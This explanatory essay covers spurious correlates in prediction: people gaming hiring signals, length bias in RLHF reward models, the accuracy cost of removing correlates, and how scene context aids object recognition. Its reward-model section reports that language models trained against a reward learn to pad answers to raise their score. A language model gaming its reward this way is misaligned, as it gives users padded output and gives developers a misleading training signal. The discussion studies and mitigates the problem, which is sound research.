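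Suppose that 1,000 people apply and half of them are skilled. A long record of contributions appears on the profiles of 80% of the skilled applicants and 20% of the unskilled ones. If the company hires everyone with such a record and no one else, it makes the right decision for 80% of applicants. A coding test that nobody can fake would give the right decision for 70%, so the record seems to be the better predictor.

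Now suppose that a cheap script can fill a profile with trivial contributions. If a fraction $g$ of the applicants without a record use it, the rule's accuracy falls to

$$0.8 - 0.3g.$$

The coding test becomes the better predictor once more than a third of them do so. If they all do, everyone has a record, so the company hires everyone and is right half the time.

The result is different if contributing makes people skilled. Suppose there is no script, and 80% of people who do the work become skilled, compared with 20% of those who don't. If every applicant without a record now does the work, the number of skilled applicants rises from 500 to 800. The company again hires everyone, but 80% of the people it hires are skilled.

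The original data are identical in the two cases, so accuracy on past applicants can't tell the company which one it faces. It has to know whether contributing produces skill or skill leads people to contribute. Miller and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Imagine a procedure that takes the data and the costs of changing each feature, and either returns a predictor that leads to improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Anyone with this procedure could use it to find the direction of an unknown causal link between two variables, A and B:

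1. Treat B as the target, and set the costs so that people will change only A.
2. If A causes B, some predictor will lead people to change A in a way that raises B, so the procedure returns a predictor.
3. If B causes A, no change to A can affect B, so the procedure reports failure.

Repeating this for every link would reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Observational data alone generally can't determine those directions, so no procedure can reliably produce good incentives from such data without further causal knowledge. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average. Miller and colleagues add that good incentives can still be designed, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

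A predictor that uses only non-causal features can still lead people to improve. An exam mark doesn't give a student knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to get a high mark, rewarding marks will make students learn. Miller and colleagues show this with a model in which a cause $X$ raises the target and the target raises a feature $Z$. The score depends only on $Z$, yet people improve if changing $X$ and $Z$ together is easier than changing $Z$ alone. The company could therefore keep using contribution records if faking them were harder than doing the work.

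*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that it can be meaningless to classify an observed feature as causal or non-causal, because the same change can have different hidden causes. A contribution record, for example, can grow because someone did real work or because they ran a script. This is a good reason to ask what people will do to change a feature. But the company would still need to know whether those actions affect skill, which is a causal question.

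### When developers train a system to score well

A *reward model* is a predictor that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first answer is better. Developers then use the scores to train the language model.

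People often prefer the longer answer, so length helps predict their choices. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality. Length is also easy to change. A job applicant has to find out what the company measures and make an effort to change it, whereas training a language model to score well automatically reinforces whatever raises the score, including padding.

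In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on held-out preferences and again after using them in training. Always picking the longer answer would have been right in 58% of the test pairs. They compared a standard reward model with three that correct for length. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per unit of length, and ODIN learns separate scores for length and quality. Their own method, FiMi-RM, fits a curve that predicts the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that curve while still predicting preferences.

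The researchers then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, and trained a language model on each set of labels to favour the higher-scoring answers, a method called direct preference optimization. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, corrected for GPT-4's bias towards longer answers. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B. A token is a word or part of a word.

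| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | When people preferred the longer answer | When people preferred the shorter answer | Win rate after training | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

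FiMi-RM had the lowest held-out accuracy but the best result after training, while the length penalty had the highest accuracy but the worst result. The differences in accuracy are under one percentage point on about 5,000 pairs and may be due to chance. Either way, they did not predict the larger differences after training. Accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer was more informative, because a reward model can't get those pairs right by favouring longer answers.

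Correction can also raise accuracy. With a second language model, Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM raised held-out accuracy from 66.4% to 67.3% and the win rate from 57.4% to 59.5%. The standard Gemma2-9B reward model was right for only 47.6% of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, worse than guessing.

This was a fairly mild test, because the language model learned from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers and training reinforces those that score well, so small flaws in the reward can have larger effects. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that, under this kind of training, correcting for length did not harm the language model's reasoning or knowledge. But the correction only reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest figure among the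 methods compared.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how training can change the length of answers when a reward still depends on length after correction. Its learned reward scored answers to mathematics problems and at first favoured short ones. Four training runs used different strengths of correction, from none to full. Answers became 35.2% shorter without correction, 4.2% shorter and 12.8% longer at the two intermediate strengths, and 33.6% longer with full correction. Under the full correction, longer answers still tended to score lower among correct answers but higher among incorrect ones.

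Full correction still gave the best accuracy on held-out problems for most of its run. But accuracy peaked and then declined in all four runs, so correcting for length did not remove the need for early stopping.

It is also unclear whether a reward model should ignore length altogether. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones. A longer answer may be better for those requests. The difficulty is rewarding useful detail without also rewarding padding.

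### The same correlates in a forecast

All of these correlates can be useful when nothing responds to the prediction. A hospital estimating next winter's pneumonia deaths should count asthma as a sign of lower risk, as long as asthmatic patients keep receiving intensive care. An economist could use contribution records to estimate how many skilled programmers live in a city, if employers don't hire by those records. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores may also predict which of two existing answers people will prefer, if nobody uses its scores to produce new ones.

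A predictor can move from one use to the other without any change to the model. If the hospital's admissions desk starts using the winter forecast to decide who gets a bed, the asthma term becomes dangerous. Retesting the model on old records would not reveal the danger, because doctors made the decisions in those records without the model.

The same limit applies to most comparisons of predictors on existing datasets. When Nastl and Hardt compared causal features with all available features on 16 prediction tasks, the outcomes were already recorded, so the new predictions could not affect them. Their results are therefore evidence about forecasting in new domains, but they do not show how the same predictors would perform once people acted on the predictions.

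## What removing a correlate costs in accuracy

Removing a correlate that might fail in a new domain often makes a model less accurate. This can happen for three reasons. The core features may be too noisy or incomplete to predict the target well by themselves. The removal procedure may damage the core features. And when training data are limited, removing a feature can change which of many equally well-fitting models the training picks, even if the feature added no information. Khani and Liang (2020) analyzed this third effect in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. A Stanford AI Lab summary of their research gives a remedy for each problem: more expressive features, a more accurate removal method, and more varied training data.

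### Weak core features

In the coloured-digits example, shape predicts the label imperfectly, so a model without colour stays at 75% accuracy in the training domain however much data it gets. A model with colour reaches 90%.

Punctuation in a review is irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the product, so a model can ignore it without losing accuracy. The word "not" is also an unreliable sign, since its effect depends on the words around it, but even a human reader needs it. Joshi, Pan and He point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers have called both kinds of correlation spurious, although only the first is safe to remove.

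Removing correlates can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 8,000 small photographs with four artificial correlates: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network correctly classified 99.2% of new images from the same distribution, but its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the combination of misleading correlates it handled worst) was 0%. Randomizing all four correlates during training raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. But the animals alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%, so randomizing the correlates lowered accuracy on ordinary images by roughly 26 points.

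The loss in accuracy depends on the network as well as the photographs. Alavi's network was trained from scratch and had barely learned to represent the animals, because the correlates were easier to learn. A network that could learn more about the animals from the same photographs would lose less accuracy.

### Damage done by the removal

Removing gender from a photograph is harder than deleting a column from a table, which leaves the other columns intact. In the Stanford AI Lab's example, a model predicts which sport a person is doing, and an attempt to hide the person's gender from it also hid the weights and the bar.

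The same thing happens with text. Language models represent a text as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and several methods are meant to erase a concept such as gender from it. These methods find the directions in which embeddings vary with the concept, then remove that variation until no linear classifier can recover the concept. This also removes information about the target if the target varies in the same directions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's profession from their CV. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender can make the professions harder to tell apart.

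Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, erases the concept while keeping the covariance between the embedding and the target unchanged. They prove that if someone fits a new linear classifier after the erasure, without penalizing large weights, every method that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions, so the loss in accuracy depends only on which directions are removed. The choice of method matters when someone keeps the original classifier or penalizes large weights in training.

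Penalizing the weights of all features that aren't known causes can also discourage reliance on a correlate. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that a squared penalty also shrinks the weights of causes nobody has identified. An absolute-value penalty, which favours models with few features, can even make the model keep the correlate and drop the cause. They tested such penalties on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They arranged for contradictions to contain negation words in the training data and broke this pattern in the test data. Penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation also made the predictions worse. A well-chosen penalty did work on their version of the coloured digits.

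Erasure can also raise accuracy, particularly when the unwanted concept dominates the embedding and has little to do with the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) examined summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French. The main direction of variation in their embeddings separated the two languages, and erasing language improved the results. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), removing unwanted concepts raised CLIP's accuracy on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam from 6.23% to 18.8%. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the closest text description. It needed no new training for this, so the problem of limited data, described next, could not arise.

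### How a redundant feature can help when data are limited

Khani and Liang study a case without either of the problems above. The core features determine the target exactly, and they also determine the correlate, so the correlate adds no information. Removing it leaves the core features intact, so with enough data, models with and without the correlate would be equally accurate.

But when there are fewer training cases than features, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

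Their smallest example has two core features and one training case:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2, \qquad \text{training case: } z = (1,0),\; s = 1,\; y = 2.$$

The training case contains no information about $z_2$. The restricted model, which can't use $s$, fits it with weights $(2, 0)$, whose squares add up to 4. The full model can split the work between $z_1$ and $s$. It gives each a weight of 1, and the squares add up to only 2. Its prediction is

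$$\hat y = z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + \alpha z_2) = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2 .$$

The full model thus in effect gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$, while the restricted model gives it a weight of 0 and the true weight is 2. The squared errors on a new case are $(2-\alpha)^2 z_2^2$ and $4z_2^2$, so removing the correlate increases the error exactly when $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4. At $\alpha = 2$ the full model makes no errors, and at $\alpha = -1$ its squared error is more than twice that of the restricted model.

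With more features, removing a correlate can help some people and hurt others. Let $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, with a single training case $(1,0,0)$. The full model acts as if the weights were $(2, 2, -2)$, and the restricted model learns $(2,0,0)$. Dropping $s$ hurts a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$, because the full model has the correct weight on $z_2$. It helps a group whose members differ mainly in $z_3$, where the full model's squared error is four times the restricted model's.

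### The general condition

Write $\theta^\star$ for the true weights of the target and $\beta^\star$ for the weights that produce the correlate, so that $y = \theta^{\star\top}z$ and $s = \beta^{\star\top}z$. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions that the training cases cover, and let $\theta_c = \Pi\theta^\star$ and $\beta_c = \Pi\beta^\star$ be the parts of the weights in those directions. The full model gives the correlate the weight

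$$w = \frac{\beta_c \cdot \theta_c}{1+\lVert \beta_c \rVert^2}.$$

Both models fit the covered directions perfectly, so all their errors come from the rest. Let $\theta_u = (I-\Pi)\theta^\star$ and $\beta_u = (I-\Pi)\beta^\star$ be the parts of the weights in the uncovered directions, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ describe how the core features vary in the group being tested. The best weight for the correlate in that group would be

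$$r = \frac{\beta_u^\top \Sigma\, \theta_u}{\beta_u^\top \Sigma\, \beta_u}.$$

By Khani and Liang's condition, removing the correlate raises the error exactly when $w$ lies between 0 and $2r$, that is, when the full model's weight $w$ is closer to the ideal $r$ than the restricted model's weight of 0 is. If the correlate doesn't vary in the uncovered directions, the two models have the same error. In the two-feature example, $w = 1$ and $r = 2/\alpha$, so removing the correlate raises the error when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, as before.

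Using the full model in effect assumes that the target and the correlate go together in unfamiliar cases much as they did in training. This assumption can hold for one group and fail for another, because $r$ depends on $\Sigma$.

### Why separate features and balanced data give no guarantee

Removing a correlate can increase or reduce a model's error even when the correlate depends on entirely different features from the target. Suppose the target equals $z_1$, the correlate equals $z_2$, and a third feature affects neither. The only training case is $(1,1,1)$. The restricted model gives each core feature a weight of 1/3, while the full model gives 1/4 to each of them and 1/4 to the correlate. Consider two new cases, both with a target of 1. For $(1,1,-2)$, the restricted model predicts 0 and the full model predicts 1/4, so removal increases the error. For $(1,-1,0)$, the predictions are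 0 and −1/4, so removal reduces it.

Khani and Liang prove that such opposite cases exist for almost any pair of true weights, given at least four core features and few enough training cases. The exception is when the target and the correlate depend on separate features, and the core features in the test data are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Removal then never raises the error, but real features seldom meet that condition.

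Another common precaution is to balance the dataset so that the target is independent of the correlate. This doesn't determine whether removing the correlate lowers accuracy either, because the full model's weight on the correlate also depends on the other features of the training cases. In an example from Khani and Liang, $y = z_1 + z_3$ and $s = z_1 + z_2 - z_3 - z_4$. The table shows their training cases and first test cases, and a second pair of test cases that reverses the result.

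| Cases | Targets | Correlate | Restricted model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| First test: (0,2,1,0) and (0,2,0,1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1/3, −1/3 |
| Second test: (0,−2,1,−4) and (0,1,0,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The correlate is always 1, so it can't help distinguish the targets. The full model still gives it a weight of 1/3 because this lets the model fit the training data with smaller weights overall. Removing the correlate helps in the first test and hurts in the second. The targets and the correlate have the same values in both tests, so those values alone don't determine the effect of removal.

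### The same preference with more data

The preference for small weights can also matter when there are more training cases than features. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse linear regression in which the target depends only on the core features, plus noise. Without a penalty on large weights, the fitted model's reliance on the correlate is zero on average. A moderate penalty usually reduces error on new data from the same distribution, but it also spreads the model's weights over the core features and the correlate, as in the two-feature example. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error leaves some reliance on the correlate, and a slightly stronger penalty would increase that reliance.

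Someone who tunes a model for in-distribution accuracy will therefore tend to leave it relying on the correlate. If the link between the correlate and the core features later disappears, this reliance adds to the error. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that one kind of model with many more parameters than training cases behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even when nobody imposes one.

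### Three experiments

Khani and Liang compared full and restricted models on three datasets, and averaged each result over 50 runs.

*Double-MNIST* places two handwritten digits side by side. The target is the digit on the left, and the correlate is the digit on the right, which matches the target in about 90% of cases. A small neural network learned from 1,000 labelled examples. Removing the correlate lowered its accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% where the digits matched, but rose from 53.4% to 64.1% where they differed.

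*CelebA* is a collection of celebrity photographs. The target was whether the person wears lipstick, and the correlate was whether they wear earrings, again with 1,000 labelled examples. In the last column of the table, the full model counts as right only if it gives the correct answer both when the earrings variable is set to "yes" and when it is set to "no".

| Group | Share of people | Full model | Restricted model | Full model, worst earrings value |
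|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 58.7% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 33.3% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 79.6% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% |

Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but the changes within groups were much larger. Accuracy fell for people who wear both or neither, and rose for those who wear only one. The first two groups make up 68% of the data, so their losses outweighed the gains. A modest shift in the population would reverse this result. If people who wear only one made up more than about 40% of the population instead of 32%, with the mix otherwise the same, the restricted model would be more accurate overall. A modest shift would also reverse the result for Double-MNIST, where the threshold is about 14% of pairs with different digits, compared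 with about 10% in the data.

The last column shows a harsher test, in which someone picks the more damaging earrings value for each person. The full model's accuracy drops to 66.7%, while the restricted model stays at 82.5% because it ignores earrings. On Double-MNIST, the full model drops to 47.3%. These are worst cases, and ordinary errors in recording the correlate would lower accuracy less.

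For the third dataset, Khani and Liang trained a simpler model, logistic regression, to recognize toxic comments, using 500 labelled comments that mentioned an identity such as "gay", "Chinese" or "male". Replacing 17 such words with a neutral token lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest gap between identities in the share of toxic comments recognized fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points, and the gap for harmless comments fell from 20.5 to 1.8. The effect was strongest for comments containing "gay". The share of toxic ones caught fell by 40 points, and the share of harmless ones correctly passed rose by 19.

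Limited data can't explain all of that loss. Khani and Liang note that some comments are toxic when they mention one identity but not another, so the removed identity word was sometimes a core feature. Annotators also labelled some comments toxic merely for stating that a user is gay, and a model without that word will be marked wrong for failing to reproduce those labels.

In the two image datasets, the restricted model lost only a recorded variable. The images still contained the earrings and the digit on the right, so the model may still have relied on them. Its accuracy of 59.1% for people who wear only earrings suggests that it did use the earrings. The experiments therefore test the theory closely, but they don't show the effect of removing the earrings from the pictures.

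The small training sets also affect the measured loss. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the full and restricted models shrank as the number of labelled examples grew. The theory predicts this, because more examples leave fewer directions uncovered. A one-point loss with 1,000 examples therefore does not reliably predict the loss with a million.

### Removing one of several correlates

Most datasets contain more than one correlate, and removing one can make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang's second example keeps $y = 2z_1+2z_2+2z_3$ and the single training case $(1,0,0)$ but has two correlates, $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. A model with both correlates gives weights of 2/3 to $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Without $s_2$, the weight on $s_1$ rises to 1. This changes the implied weight on $z_2$ from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2, so the error grows for people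 who differ mainly in $z_2$.

They saw a small effect of this kind on CelebA. One model used hair colour and earrings as extra features, and another used earrings alone. Dropping hair colour reduced accuracy for people who wear only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy for the worst earrings value fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Alavi shows that it can occur even if the model's reliance on the remaining correlates doesn't increase. For example, a model might tell water birds from land birds by adding up evidence. The bird contributes 3 points towards the right answer, while the background contributes 4 and a watermark 2, each for or against it. If the background misleads but the watermark helps, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the model is right. Without the watermark to offset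 the background, the total is −1, and the model is wrong.

In the worst case, when both correlates mislead, removing the watermark still raises the total from −3 to −1. Removing only the background would be enough to get every case right, because the bird's 3 points outweigh the watermark's 2. In Alavi's model, removing a correlate never lowers worst-group accuracy, and leaving some correlates in is safe as long as the core feature outweighs them combined.

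Alavi tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, some with a watermark. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5% after ordinary training. Randomizing the background in training raised this to 93.4%, randomizing the watermark raised it to 85.8%, and randomizing both raised it to 98.2%. But where only the watermark was misleading, randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. Where only the background was misleading, randomizing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2%.

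The loss in accuracy can be much larger when many correlates remain. In a version of the cats-and-dogs experiment, Alavi randomized four of eight correlates. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

### Recovering the loss with unlabelled data

If the loss comes from limited data, *robust self-training* can recover some of it. Khani and Liang use the method as follows:

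1. Train the full model on the labelled cases.
2. Use it to predict targets for many unlabelled cases in which the correlate is known.
3. Train a model without the correlate on the true labels and these predictions together.

In the two-feature example, an unlabelled case $(0,1)$ has a correlate of $\alpha$, so the full model predicts $\alpha$. A restricted model that learns from both cases gets weights $(2,\alpha)$ and makes the same predictions as the full model without $s$ as an input. Khani and Liang prove that this works in their linear setting whenever there are more independent unlabelled cases than features.

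With about 50,000 unlabelled images, self-training brought accuracy on Double-MNIST back to 92.7%, the same as the full model's. On CelebA it recovered 0.7 of the one percentage point lost, and on the toxic comments it recovered about half of the loss.

The method can also reproduce the full model's mistakes. If $\alpha = -1$ in the example, the self-trained model has the same poor weight for $z_2$ as the full model, and the plain restricted model is better. On Double-MNIST, accuracy for pairs of different digits was 56.7% after self-training, which erased most of the improvement from removing the correlate. Results on CelebA were better than the theory predicts. Accuracy for people who wear only earrings was 58.7%, almost as high as for the restricted model.

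### Larger and pretrained models

There is little evidence on the role of limited data in modern models. No published study appears to have repeated Khani and Liang's comparison in a large pretrained model, with and without one correlate and at several training set sizes. Alavi's bird experiment used pretrained networks, including CLIP, but it tested the effect of several correlates rather than the amount of data. Zawish and Davy (2026) found in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* that masking parts of the image could greatly raise or lower CLIP's worst-group accuracy, depending on the dataset.

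In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the closest result for a larger model. They collected 124 kinds of misleading cue in photographs, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, and generated images in which each cue suggests a wrong answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures, on some of these images. Its accuracy on cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%.

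Yang and colleagues conclude that the model's normal performance had depended partly on such shortcuts. That is plausible, but the tempting answer was wrong in all the generated images, so the model may have learned to avoid tempting answers rather than to ignore the cues. This would also hurt it on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. The experiment shows that training against shortcuts can lower accuracy considerably, but it can't separate the three reasons for the loss.

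How much such training helps depends on how strong the correlation was in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several methods on data where the correlation reversed after training. On a set of altered handwritten digits, the methods did not substantially outperform ordinary training when the training correlation was 85% or less. At 95%, most raised the AUC by roughly 5 to 10 points. When the correlation is moderate, the protection may not justify even a small loss of ordinary accuracy.

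### Measuring the cost

Training models with and without the correlate on the same data, then comparing them on the same held-out cases, shows how much removal reduces accuracy. The comparison should cover each group defined by the target and the correlate, as well as the average. With two correlates, the groups should cover every combination, because testing each correlate separately can miss cases where one had been making up for the other. Averaging the changes across groups, weighted by each group's expected share of cases in use, gives the likely effect after deployment.

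Repeating the comparison at several training sizes, for example with 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 cases, can help explain the gap between the models. If the gap shrinks steadily as the training set grows, limited data are probably responsible, and more labelled cases or self-training should help. If the gap levels off, the core features are probably incomplete or the removal has damaged them. Giving the restricted model the recorded value of the correlate as a separate input can distinguish these two causes. If its accuracy recovers, the correlate supplied the missing information. If not, the removal probably also removed other useful information.

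Measuring accuracy reliably in a small group takes a large test set. In a test set of 10,000 photographs from CelebA, about 340 people wear earrings but no lipstick, and the standard error of an accuracy near 59% in that group is about 2.7 points. A single test of that size could easily detect the 26-point gain that Khani and Liang found in the group, but not a gain of one or two points. Training each model several times from different random starting points also helps, because differences of less than a point in overall average accuracy can be due to chance in a single run.

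## Context as evidence in object recognition

When researchers try to remove a correlate from photographs, they often target the background. A grassy field is good evidence that a brown shape in the distance is a cow, even though the field doesn't make the animal a cow. Psychologists have measured how much this kind of evidence helps people recognize objects, and computer scientists have since run similar tests on neural networks.

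### Experiments on people

In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed students a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly showed them an object to name. The object either belonged in the scene, like a loaf of bread, or was out of place, like a drum. Some out-of-place objects looked like one that belonged, such as a mailbox shaped like a loaf. In a fourth condition, the students saw no scene. All 64 students took part in all four conditions, according to a handout for psychology classes (ShortCutsTV, 2017). It reports that they correctly named 83% of the objects after a fitting scene and 63% without a scene. After an unfitting scene they named 49%, or 40% if the object looked like one that belonged there.

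*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) reprints experiments that Davenport published with Mary Potter in 2004. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs and showed each one for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled picture. Half of the objects fitted the scene, like a zebra on the African plains, and half did not, like a zebra in a living room. Twelve people correctly named 82% of the fitting objects and 68% of the others. The objects also affected recognition of the backgrounds, which another twelve people named correctly in 70% of the scenes with a fitting object and 54% of the others.

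A third group saw the same objects on plain white and named 91% of them, more than people named with a fitting scene. Palmer's students, however, had done better with a fitting scene than without one. This may be because Palmer showed the scene first, so students could use it without the scene making the object harder to see. Davenport and Potter's viewers had to separate the object from its surroundings, and Davenport suggests that an isolated object is easier to recognize because its outline is clear. A real background can therefore supply information and also make the object harder to see, and deleting the background removes both effects.

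Some psychologists doubt that scenes affect perception at all. In older experiments, people saw a word such as "sofa", then a scene, and said whether the scene had contained a sofa. They were more inclined to say yes for a living room, even when it had no sofa. As Davenport recounts, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson corrected for this bias in 1998 and found that people did no better when the object fitted the scene. They also found no advantage when people chose between two objects that suited the scene equally well. Davenport replies that her viewers had no list of names to choose from. Only 1 of 168 trials with an object that didn't fit led a viewer to name the one that would have, so guessing from the scene was rare.

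The dispute matters less for prediction, because a guess based on the scene is still right more often than a blind guess. Offering a choice between two objects that fit the scene equally well removes the information that makes the scene useful.

### Why context helps most when the view is poor

Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The role of context in object recognition*, review such experiments and describe context as a source of probabilities for which objects are present, where, and at what size. They note that its influence is clearest when an object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. In one of their pictures, viewers see a car and a pedestrian on a blurry street, although the pedestrian is the same shape as the car, rotated 90 degrees.

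Bayes' rule explains the pattern. Let $L$ stand for a loaf, $M$ for a mailbox, $s$ for the scene and $v$ for the view of the object itself. If an object looks the same whatever scene it is in, then

$$\frac{P(L\mid v,s)}{P(M\mid v,s)}=\frac{P(L\mid s)}{P(M\mid s)}\times\frac{P(v\mid L)}{P(v\mid M)} .$$

The first factor on the right comes from the scene and the second from the object's appearance. Suppose that loaves and mailboxes are equally common overall, but that loaves are 20 times as common as mailboxes in kitchens. A clear view of a loaf might favour "loaf" by 1,000 to 1. That alone makes the viewer 99.9% sure, so knowing that the scene is a kitchen adds almost nothing. A blurred view might favour "loaf" by only 2 to 1, which makes the viewer 67% sure. Knowing that the scene is a kitchen then raises the odds to 40 to 1, or 98%.

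If the object in the kitchen is a mailbox, the setting wrongly favours "loaf" by 20 to 1. A clear view that favours "mailbox" by 1,000 to 1 outweighs the setting, and the viewer is still 98% sure of the right answer. With a blurred view that favours "mailbox" by only 2 to 1, the combined odds favour "loaf" by 10 to 1, and the viewer wrongly sees a loaf.

If streets favour mailboxes as strongly as kitchens favour loaves, a viewer who follows the scene in every blurred picture will be right about 95% of the time, compared with 67% for a viewer who follows the blurred shape. The scene is therefore the better guide as long as it points to the right object in more than 67% of blurred pictures. When pictures are clear, a viewer who weighs the evidence correctly follows the shape anyway, so a change in which objects appear in which scenes does little harm.

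Experiments support the prediction about poor views. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, recruited 80 people for each of ten online experiments. In the main ones, participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds and named an object whose position a box had just marked. When the researchers hid everything outside the box, people correctly named 14% of the smallest objects, which were about as wide as a little finger at arm's length, and 67% of the largest, which were about eight times as wide. Showing the whole photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to roughly 66%, and by 1.1 for the largest, to roughly 74%.

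The surroundings helped just as much when they were moderately blurred, and they gave some benefit even when people saw them for only 25 milliseconds before the object appeared. But a meaningless texture with similar visual statistics did not help, and surroundings from an unrelated photograph made people less accurate than no surroundings. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that in low-resolution images, people who saw only the context were about as accurate as people who saw only the object.

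### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, asked how much neural networks rely on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They then used software to separate the foregrounds from the backgrounds, so they could delete either one or paste a foreground onto another image's background. Most of the networks were ResNet-50s, a standard design at the time.

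Networks trained only on backgrounds scored about 40 to 50%, both on other backgrounds and on ordinary photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this success may come from the objects, because the patch that replaces an object can reveal its size. A network trained only on foregrounds scored about 23% on the background images, which suggests that those images do contain a little information about the objects.

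When a network trained on ordinary photographs was tested on more of them, the backgrounds helped far more often than they hurt. For about 35% of the test images, the network was right on the full photograph but wrong when the object was placed on a random background. The original background caused a mistake in only 3% of the images.

The 35% figure overstates the need, though, because pasting makes an image unusual, with rough edges, traces of the old background and mismatched lighting. A random background can also mislead. Xiao and colleagues controlled for the pasting by also placing objects on backgrounds from other images of the same class. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on three versions of the data.

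| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Pasted onto a matching background | Pasted onto a random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Pasted onto a matching background | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Pasted onto a random background | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

In the first row, accuracy is 32 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on ordinary photographs. About 12 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the correct class, so the remaining 20 are a better measure of how much the network relied on the link between background and class.

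Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on images with random backgrounds by about 18 points (17.3 in the paper's text) but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13. If these were the only two kinds of image, the network trained on random backgrounds would be more accurate overall when more than about 41% of images had random backgrounds.

The trade looks more favourable when compared with the middle row, a network trained on pasted images with matching backgrounds. That network could still learn which backgrounds go with which class, yet it lost 11 points on ordinary photographs, so most of the 13-point loss for the network trained on random backgrounds may come from training on pasted images. The random-background network was 1.8 points worse than the matching-background one on ordinary photographs, 3.1 points worse on pasted images with matching backgrounds, and 20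 points better on pasted images with random backgrounds. It would be the better choice for pasted images if more than about 13% of them had random backgrounds.

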